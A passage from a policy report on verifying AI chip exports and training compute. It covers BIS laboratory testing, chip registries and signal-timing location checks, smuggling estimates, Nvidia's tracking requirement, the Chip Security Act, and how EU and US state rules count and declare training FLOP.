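- the chips are not for military or weapons use, and the buyer has procedures to keep prohibited users from reaching them remotely;
- a qualified independent laboratory will review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. It cannot be under Chinese control, own a stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export beyond its fee. It checks that the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth (how fast the chip exchanges data with other hardware) are no higher than the exporter stated. It can test a sample of the chips, but it must choose the sample itself. BIS announced that the tests would verify "performance and security", but the four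 measures named in the rule all concern performance. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security separately.

The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to please its client. BIS has a strong check on this because it can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Every exporter using that laboratory then loses access to the more favourable review until it names another laboratory.

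Testing on US soil also means that chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the US government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds.

The first obstacle to sales seems to have come from China. When BIS posted the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. This was an American official's view from before the rule took effect, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese companies later bought. Still, it suggests that even a thorough certificate achieves little if the buyer's government does not want the chips.

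### Whose word is worth most

The designer knows the chip best and, if dishonest, has the most to gain from understating its performance. BIS relies on established companies also having a lot to lose. If Apple gave TSMC a false datasheet, it would risk its approved status and with it the easy export of all its advanced chips. A shell company set up for a single order has no reputation to protect, so vetting is especially important for this kind of attestation.

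A foundry knows the manufacturing process and die size from its own production line, so it can calculate the maximum number of transistors without trusting the customer. It doesn't see what happens to the die after shipping it, unless it also does the packaging. The packager sees how many dies go into the finished chip and whether high-bandwidth memory sits beside them, so it is best placed to notice someone combining small dies into a large chip. It may need the foundry's help to count the transistors.

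Both companies earn money from the customer whose chip they are judging. The 2025 rule also left a gap because the foundry's own packaging had to take place outside the embargoed countries, but an approved packager's did not. CSIS cites reports that TSMC had gone further than the rule required and stopped outsourcing packaging to China, even to approved companies.

Only the laboratory measures performance directly, but it needs finished chips, so it cannot help a foundry decide whether to accept an order. It also tests only a sample, so it can miss prohibited chips, and BIS does not prescribe a sample size. Suppose a shipment of 10,000 chips contains 100 of a faster, prohibited type. A random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. If there were 1,000 prohibited chips, the sample would miss them all in only about one in 200 shipments. A sample of this size is therefore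 enough to catch a manufacturer that mislabels a whole product line, but would probably miss a few prohibited chips hidden among thousands.

These attestations could be checked against each other. If a designer claimed a very low TPP for a chip that the foundry estimated at 60 billion transistors, someone should ask what the transistors were for, and a laboratory could test the first chips to settle the question. The current rules do not require this comparison, because an approved designer's statement is sufficient by itself. An international scheme would also need laboratories that no single government could disqualify at will.

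### What a test at the factory cannot show

Even a perfectly accurate test applies to one chip at a time. A chip with a tenth of an H100's performance would have a TPP of about 1,580, just below the lowest limit of 1,600, so it would be outside both classes however dense it was. Ten of them would have the same total TPP as an H100. They would have to exchange much more data with each other, which would make them less convenient to use, but a buyer who could not get an H100 might accept that. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead counts the combined capacity of a cluster, so 170 of these chips in one building would exceed its limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

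How well chips work together depends heavily on the connections between them. The January 2026 rule requires the laboratory to check interconnect bandwidth against the exporter's figure but sets no maximum, so two chips with the same TPP and memory could both qualify even if one was far better suited to a large training run.

TPP is also a theoretical peak. Each H100 in the imagined data centre completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. Better software could raise that share years after the sale without changing the chip's TPP. If a manufacturer used software to slow a chip down to meet a limit, a laboratory would measure the slower speed, but a skilled owner might later be able to remove the restriction.

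BIS now counts chips together in one part of its rules. The remote-access controls of November 2026 apply to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or certain other countries. That is roughly 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The imagined data centre has about 158 million TPP, so it could reach the limit by renting less than a tenth of its chips to such companies. To apply the limit, an official would need to know how many chips are in the building and who is using them, and no one can establish either when a chip leaves the factory.

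## Keeping track of certified chips after sale

A chip certified at the factory may pass through several companies before anyone switches it on. An official who relies on the certificate a year later needs to know that the chip in a particular rack is the one the issuer certified, and that it is still at its recorded location. The easiest check is to read the label on the hardware. Another is to time how long the chip takes to answer a signal, which is much harder to fake.

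### Identity and the registry

An inspector can read a chip's serial number, but a smuggler can copy that number onto other equipment. Advanced chips also hold a secret cryptographic key. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a message with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature without learning the secret. Attestation is much stronger evidence than a label, but it works only while the chip is switched on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using serial numbers to screen a site and attestation to confirm what the labels say.

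Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a skilled attacker with physical access to a chip might still be able to extract its key, which would let another machine impersonate the chip. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy. However, the tests were small, and a registry would have to tell millions of chips apart.

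A chip's first entry in the registry is fairly easy because few factories make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen used processes below 14 nanometres. Later entries are harder because chips can pass through several sellers. Nvidia sells some directly to the companies that will use them, but others go to a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro, then to one of a few large distributors, then to one of many small resellers around the world. If the imagined data centre bought its 10,000 H100s from such resellers, each chip changed hands four times and the registry needs 40,000 updates. A database can easily handle that many, but small resellers abroad have to be willing to file theirs.

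BIS already has licence applications and export filings, which show how many chips a buyer has received over time but not how many the buyer still has. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but companies with Data Center Validated End User status, a form of advance approval, must keep them and report twice a year.

US law gives sellers only a limited reason to track their chips after sale. Nvidia is not liable for a reseller's actions unless Nvidia has "knowledge" that the reseller plans to divert the chips. It must, however, investigate warning signs and cannot deliberately avoid learning of them. Under Belfield's proposal, the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip, so every seller in the chain would want to record the next transfer.

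### Inspecting the racks

With a registry, an inspector knows which chips should be in the building. Before the visit, the owner sends a rack map and a list of serial numbers. The inspector then picks chips at random, reads their serial numbers and photographs them. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits as highly effective but expensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to deceive inspectors after the real servers had been sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

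*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes an older case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed 2,400 real chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Inspectors could expose a dummy server by switching it on and requesting an attestation, but they would have to check again later to discover that real chips had been moved.

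Repeat inspections are cheaper over live video, though this is a weaker check than being in the room. The auditor tells staff which rack to open and asks them to hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a recording or an AI-generated video as live.

The inspector can also ask for the chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS choose serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check each chip and send it back. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because owners already replace faulty hardware. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s, the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year.

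For the imagined data centre, that rate would mean 45 chips a year. Asking for another 45 would double the number of swaps, but would give BIS about a 90% chance of catching an owner who had diverted 500 of the 10,000 chips. If the owner had diverted only 100, the chance would fall to about 36%. The deadline is meant to show that a chip was already in the country, but it is weaker evidence for countries a few hours' flight from China.

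### Timing a signal

Location verification checks where a chip is by timing its reply to a message, instead of by a visit. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the signed reply in advance.

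Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 5 ms puts the chip within about 500 km of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables rarely run in a straight line and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. If a chip in Singapore took 30 ms to reply to a server there, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km, an area that includes southern China. The owner could no longer prove that the chip was in Singapore, and the delay would not provide false proof that it was somewhere else. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats added delay as a warning sign in itself.

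The distance from the server to the nearest forbidden territory determines how quickly a chip must reply. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 19 ms cannot be there. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to reply to a server there in less than 1.5 ms, and signing the reply might take much of that time.

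The figure of 200 km applies to ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per ms, so a cautious official would read 5 ms as 750 km. Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private connections can make a chip look closer than it is. That could happen if the official estimated distance from typical internet delays, which are well above the physical minimum. A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum avoids this problem but leaves a larger area where the chip could be. It does not protect against an attacker who takes over a landmark server and reports false times.

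Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be, because it must be within range of all of them. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of "several dozen". GPS would be more precise, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes timing as harder to falsify.

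Engineers have tried the method on H100s. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a small team built a prototype in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software. Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary. Nvidia has told Reuters that its tool can identify the country a chip is in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Neither claim includes an error rate, which a regulator would want measured on thousands of chips in ordinary data centres, including some whose owners were trying to cheat.

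In 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timing chips' replies to a server with physically inspecting the chips, and found timing more cost-effective. They recommend a timing system with a small number of inspections. The combination makes sense because a quick, valid reply proves only that the chip's key was near the server at that moment. It cannot show whether someone has copied the key, who is using the chip or what the chip is computing.

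### Chips that do not answer

A chip that is switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship cannot sign anything, and smugglers can move it during that time. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claim in the Super Micro case that about $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Servers moved that quickly might never have run in the country where they were supposed to be.

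A scheme could deal with this by setting deadlines, so that a chip's certificate would lapse unless it responded, say, within 60 days of delivery and once a month after that. The registry is essential because it lists the chips that should have responded. Suppose 9,700 of the 10,000 H100s respond. Faults at the supercomputing centre's rate would account for about 45 of the missing 300 over a year. The owner may have the rest in storage as spares, and an inspector can ask to see them by serial number.

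Deadlines can reveal a diversion only after it has happened. To monitor goods in transit, companies used to send employees with the shipment to account for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this method expensive and open to abuse. According to a 2025 Reuters report relayed in Garattoni's *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência*, US authorities have instead hidden trackers in the packaging of some AI servers and inside the servers themselves. These trackers may help an investigation, but because they are hidden from the buyer, they could hardly be part of a certificate the buyer had agreed to.

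### How many chips go missing

Published figures for smuggled chips differ by a factor of more than a hundred, largely because they measure different things. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used records of individual transactions. It found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips on suspicious routes through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. At $10,000 to $40,000 each, that is about 335 to 1,340 chips. This is a minimum, because C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips.

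Broader estimates are much higher. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, enough to fill the imagined data centre 14 times. On that estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of China's capacity for training models, with a high-end figure of 40%. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times figure of $1 billion of smuggled chips in three months. At the same prices, that is 25,000 to 100,000 chips, which is compatible with 140,000 a year. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it.

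In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion, but by October 2026 the company was calling the known amount insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

The criminal cases make that hard to accept, although most of the claims below are still allegations. Besides the $510 million in the Super Micro case, US prosecutors have accused smuggling rings of trying to send more than $160 million of Nvidia processors to China. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of shipping more than $300 million of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. The three cases involve nearly $1 billion of equipment, about 70 times the value C4ADS found on the Southeast Asian routes.

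The largest case may involve Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States. C4ADS linked it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. El Español cites a Reuters report that a former Megaspeed executive helped send at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it will cooperate.

Import statistics are harder to interpret. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia import far more AI chips than their economies' size would suggest. He sees this as a sign of smuggling, but some of the chips are probably still there, rented to Chinese firms over the internet. ChinaTalk estimates that such rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. BIS's November 2026 rule now requires licences for chips going to all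 four countries.

The traces that chips leave in finished models also do not show whether the chips were smuggled or rented. The research group UnemploymentLabs found numerical patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in six Chinese models. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the researchers' warning that the patterns do not show where the chips were. Location checks on every exported Blackwell would help to distinguish smuggling from renting.

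### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Nvidia has begun to require a form of location checking from some customers. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which it presented in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026, helps data-centre operators monitor the health, use and location of their chips. At first it was optional. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, because an operator could decline to install it.

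In early November 2026, Nvidia made running its Fleet Intelligence software a condition of official partner status for new cloud companies in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which gives Nvidia some leverage over them. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, so that it can verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS inspections, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery.

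The operator installs a program that sends readings from its servers to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool supports cryptographic attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for the older Hopper chips. The H100s in the imagined data centre are Hopper chips, so the evidence of their identity would be weaker.

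Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that the company did not say how many it should cover. Buyers had acquired roughly 20 million H100-equivalents from all manufacturers by the end of 2025, so the share covered is probably a few per cent at most. Nvidia also gave no deadline for installing the software or penalty for refusing.

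Nvidia's incentives are another problem, because it would be checking customers it wants to keep. Shortly before the first requirement, Huang defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips there. He resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and returned 11 days later. Nvidia's count may be right, but a regulator would need to repeat it with data that Nvidia did not control.

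### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks from every exporter of advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, originally covered chips in entry 3A090 and the related entry 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of exported chips, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the department would also study further safeguards.

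The Act does not prescribe a method. Infobae lists site inspections, sworn company statements and signals from the chip as acceptable. These methods differ in reliability, since a buyer willing to forge shipping papers would presumably also sign a false statement.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the annual defence bill. The version under discussion would require location tracking or inventory monitoring. In early December 2026, Congress still had to release and pass the defence bill, but its prospects looked good because Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

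Chipmakers have mainly objected that the requirements may not be feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its announcement of 30 November makes the objection hard to maintain.

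It is less clear whether the checks would hold up against a determined government. CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial chip security is not usually designed to stop a well-funded attacker who has the hardware, and would need considerable strengthening. Avellar and Grunewald accept that every method can fail, but argue that a check is still useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. That standard is reasonable for export controls, but a treaty between rivals would need a higher one.

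Nvidia has also objected that tracking could weaken the chips' security, and says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." One precedent for this worry is the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read private data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the Act forbids such features. But the clause it quotes says only that the Act should not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). A manufacturer could apparently still add one voluntarily.

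Foreign buyers may still suspect that the chips contain backdoors. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia denies that its chips have any. Some owners keep their data centres disconnected from outside networks for security, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests periodic on-site audits in such cases.

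Cost looks like the weakest objection. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Even $12.5 million is about half a per cent of what Nvidia earned in one recent quarter from selling less advanced chips to China. Investigating the chips that fail a check could cost the government more, and BIS is already short of money.

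If an investigation finds a chip in China, the Act provides no way to switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require every advanced chip to have an operating licence and to verify it before connecting.

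## Calculating and declaring the compute of a training run

A regulator who wants to know what the chips in a data centre have been computing starts with the developer's own figure for training compute. The developer can calculate this figure from the model's design or from the use of the chips. Either calculation fits on one line, but deciding which operations to count is harder.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives formulas for both methods and applies them to eight unnamed models.

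### Counting from the model

A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that training changes). In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass needs about twice as many operations, which makes six in all:

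training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A token counts every time the model trains on it. One developer in the annex had 61 billion tokens but trained its model on them 164 times, so the Commission entered about 10 trillion tokens.

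The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. The European Commission treats this work as negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. Almost every language model would pass that test. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whom the Commission cites, use a stricter test that replaces the number of parameters with the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For a model with a width of 16,000, the omitted work starts to matter when passages approach 190,000 tokens, so a developer who trains on very long documents should count it separately.

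### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no information about the model's design:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. As an illustration, suppose that 16,000 H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, run for 70 days at 40% utilisation:

16,000 × (6.05 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

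This matches the total for Llama because the 70-day duration was chosen to make it match and does not come from Meta's record of the run. In practice, the number of chips often changes during training, so the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds up the results.

This method works for any type of model, including image generators, for which the six-operations formula may not hold. A cloud company that rents out the chips could also do a rough version of the calculation without seeing its customer's code.

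### Why the two totals disagree

Utilisation is usually the least certain number. In the illustration, 35% would give 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 45% would give 4.3 × 10²⁵. Chip-hours also include time spent waiting for data, testing the model and repeating work after a fault, none of which adds training tokens.

Developers can also differ in whether they count repeated calculations towards utilisation. To save memory, many discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass increases the work from six operations per parameter and token to eight, which would raise Llama's total to about 5.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission does not require developers to count the repeated work, but a utilisation figure measured from chip activity might include it.

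The Commission's own examples suggest how much estimates from chip-hours and from the six-operations formula can differ. For a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours of H100 time, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the six-operations formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Either utilisation was far below 50%, or many of the hours were used for something else, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate.

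Developers may use any method they judge, to the best of their ability, to be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. For Llama's reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that allows a true figure from about 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 4.9 × 10²⁵. This wide margin matters only near a threshold. The main EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer who estimated 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith might have used 1.2 × 10²⁵. An estimate would have to be below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ to be safely under the threshold.

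*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both calculations, because a large gap between them would give a regulator a reason to ask questions. The guidelines require only one, but they also require developers to document their assumptions, so the Commission could ask for the missing numbers.

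### What belongs in the total

The general rule in the guidelines is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission says a complete list is impossible because methods change too quickly, but it does decide several cases:

| Activity | Counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold? |
|---|---|
| Initial training on a large body of data | Yes |
| Later training by the same developer | Yes |
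| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Training a parent model that the new one imitates | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Research that only teaches the staff something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

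Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, since there is no backward pass. If a model the size of Llama wrote 10 trillion tokens and its developer kept 1 trillion, generating the tokens would take 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the trillion it kept would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

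Reinforcement learning raises a similar issue. The model attempts a task many times, and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. The Commission's list does not mention these attempts, but they resemble private synthetic data, so the general rule seems to include them all. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the initial run. A developer with the same split and an initial run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would finish with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, so it would have to notify the Commission even though no single run had crossed the threshold.

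Fine-tuning means further training to adapt an existing model. When the original developer does it, the operations count toward the model's total training compute, even after release. When another company does it, it becomes legally responsible as a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so very few companies that fine-tune it would take on a provider's duties.

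Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, is the most obvious gap. Suppose a developer distils Llama into a model with 70 billion parameters, using 15 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, and the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama does not count. But Llama would also have to process the 15 trillion tokens to produce the outputs that the small model imitates, which would take another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The exclusion covers only Llama's own training, so under the general rule this processing appears to count and would put the small model over the threshold. A developer could easily read the rule differently, so the Commission should clarify it.

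By contrast, if the developer had started a new model from Llama's parameters, all the compute used to train Llama would count. Two models with similar abilities could therefore have very different declared totals. Erben and colleagues warn that every such definition gives developers a reason to choose methods that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

Excluding failed runs is simple but not always sensible. A developer might use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, abandon it and start again with better settings. If only the staff's experience carries over, the guidelines leave the abandoned run out of the new model's total. That suits a law about products, because no customer uses the abandoned model. A treaty that limited training would have to count the run, since the developer could keep the model and use it in secret. The list does not cover the smaller case of a run that crashes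 and resumes from a saved copy. The general rule probably excludes the lost work, because it did not contribute to the finished model, but a total calculated from chip-hours will include it unless someone subtracts it.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, whereas TPP, the BIS measure for chips, gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. Precision still affects the hardware calculation, because a chip's peak speed depends on it. A developer who trained with 8-bit numbers but entered the 16-bit peak speed would report half the true total.

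Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. In these "mixture-of-experts" models, a small component directs each token to a few specialised groups of parameters. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for any one token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Applying the six-operations formula to all the parameters gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while applying it to only the active ones gives 6 × 10²⁴, which is closer to the work the chips did. If a declaration form doesn't specify which parameters to count, the declared total could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20. The Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, and developers of other models have to count the operations in each pass.

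### Declaring a run in the European Union

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission normally puts a model in this class if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The compute measured against this lower threshold includes only operations that directly changed the model's parameters.

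The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", comparable to those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main run begins, because they reserve computing time well in advance. The owner of the imagined data centre would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 29 days of a 90-day run, but it would know from its plans to expect a total of about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would therefore have to notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate, perhaps before training started.

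The notification can be short, but it must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. Erben and colleagues would also ask for the training time, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the basic design of the model, which would let an official repeat the calculation. They also suggest a first notice three to four weeks before training, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final, because the provider cannot describe what the model can do before training it.

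A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute used to train it, and support this with test results. The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument, because it regards them as managing a risk that still exists. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

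These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, but not those for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that calculates compute differently should expect to have to defend the result.

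The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the AI Office now expects companies to have checked for themselves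 whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk.

That leaves the initial decision to the companies. An open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objects that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use.

### California and New York

US state laws set the threshold ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the law by switching to integer arithmetic. The total includes the original run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes.

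SB 53 covers developers based on compute but does not require them to publish the total. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with 3% of a large company's turnover.

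New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. As amended in 2026, it resembles the California law and places its main duties on developers above the same revenue limit. Those developers must publish a safety framework, register with the state, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The 10²⁶ figure goes back to the 2023 executive order, since revoked. At the state level, it first appeared in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill. Pistillo and colleagues record that the bill's final version also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million.

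The 16,000 H100s in the illustration would cross the EU threshold of 10²⁵ in 18 days but would need about six months to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶. The training compute of Llama 3.1 405B is above the first and well below the second. A company also could not send the same total to every regulator, because the definitions of training compute differ. For example, SB 53 does not name synthetic data in its definition, so a developer might reasonably include the compute used to generate synthetic data in its EU total but leave that compute out of its California total.

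### Why a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the trend continued, a model that needed that much compute in June 2024 would need about 7 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2026, 30 months later. The figure would be 2.3 × 10²⁴ at the slow end of the interval and 1.6 × 10²³ at the fast end. All three figures are well below the threshold, but the highest is about 14 times the lowest.

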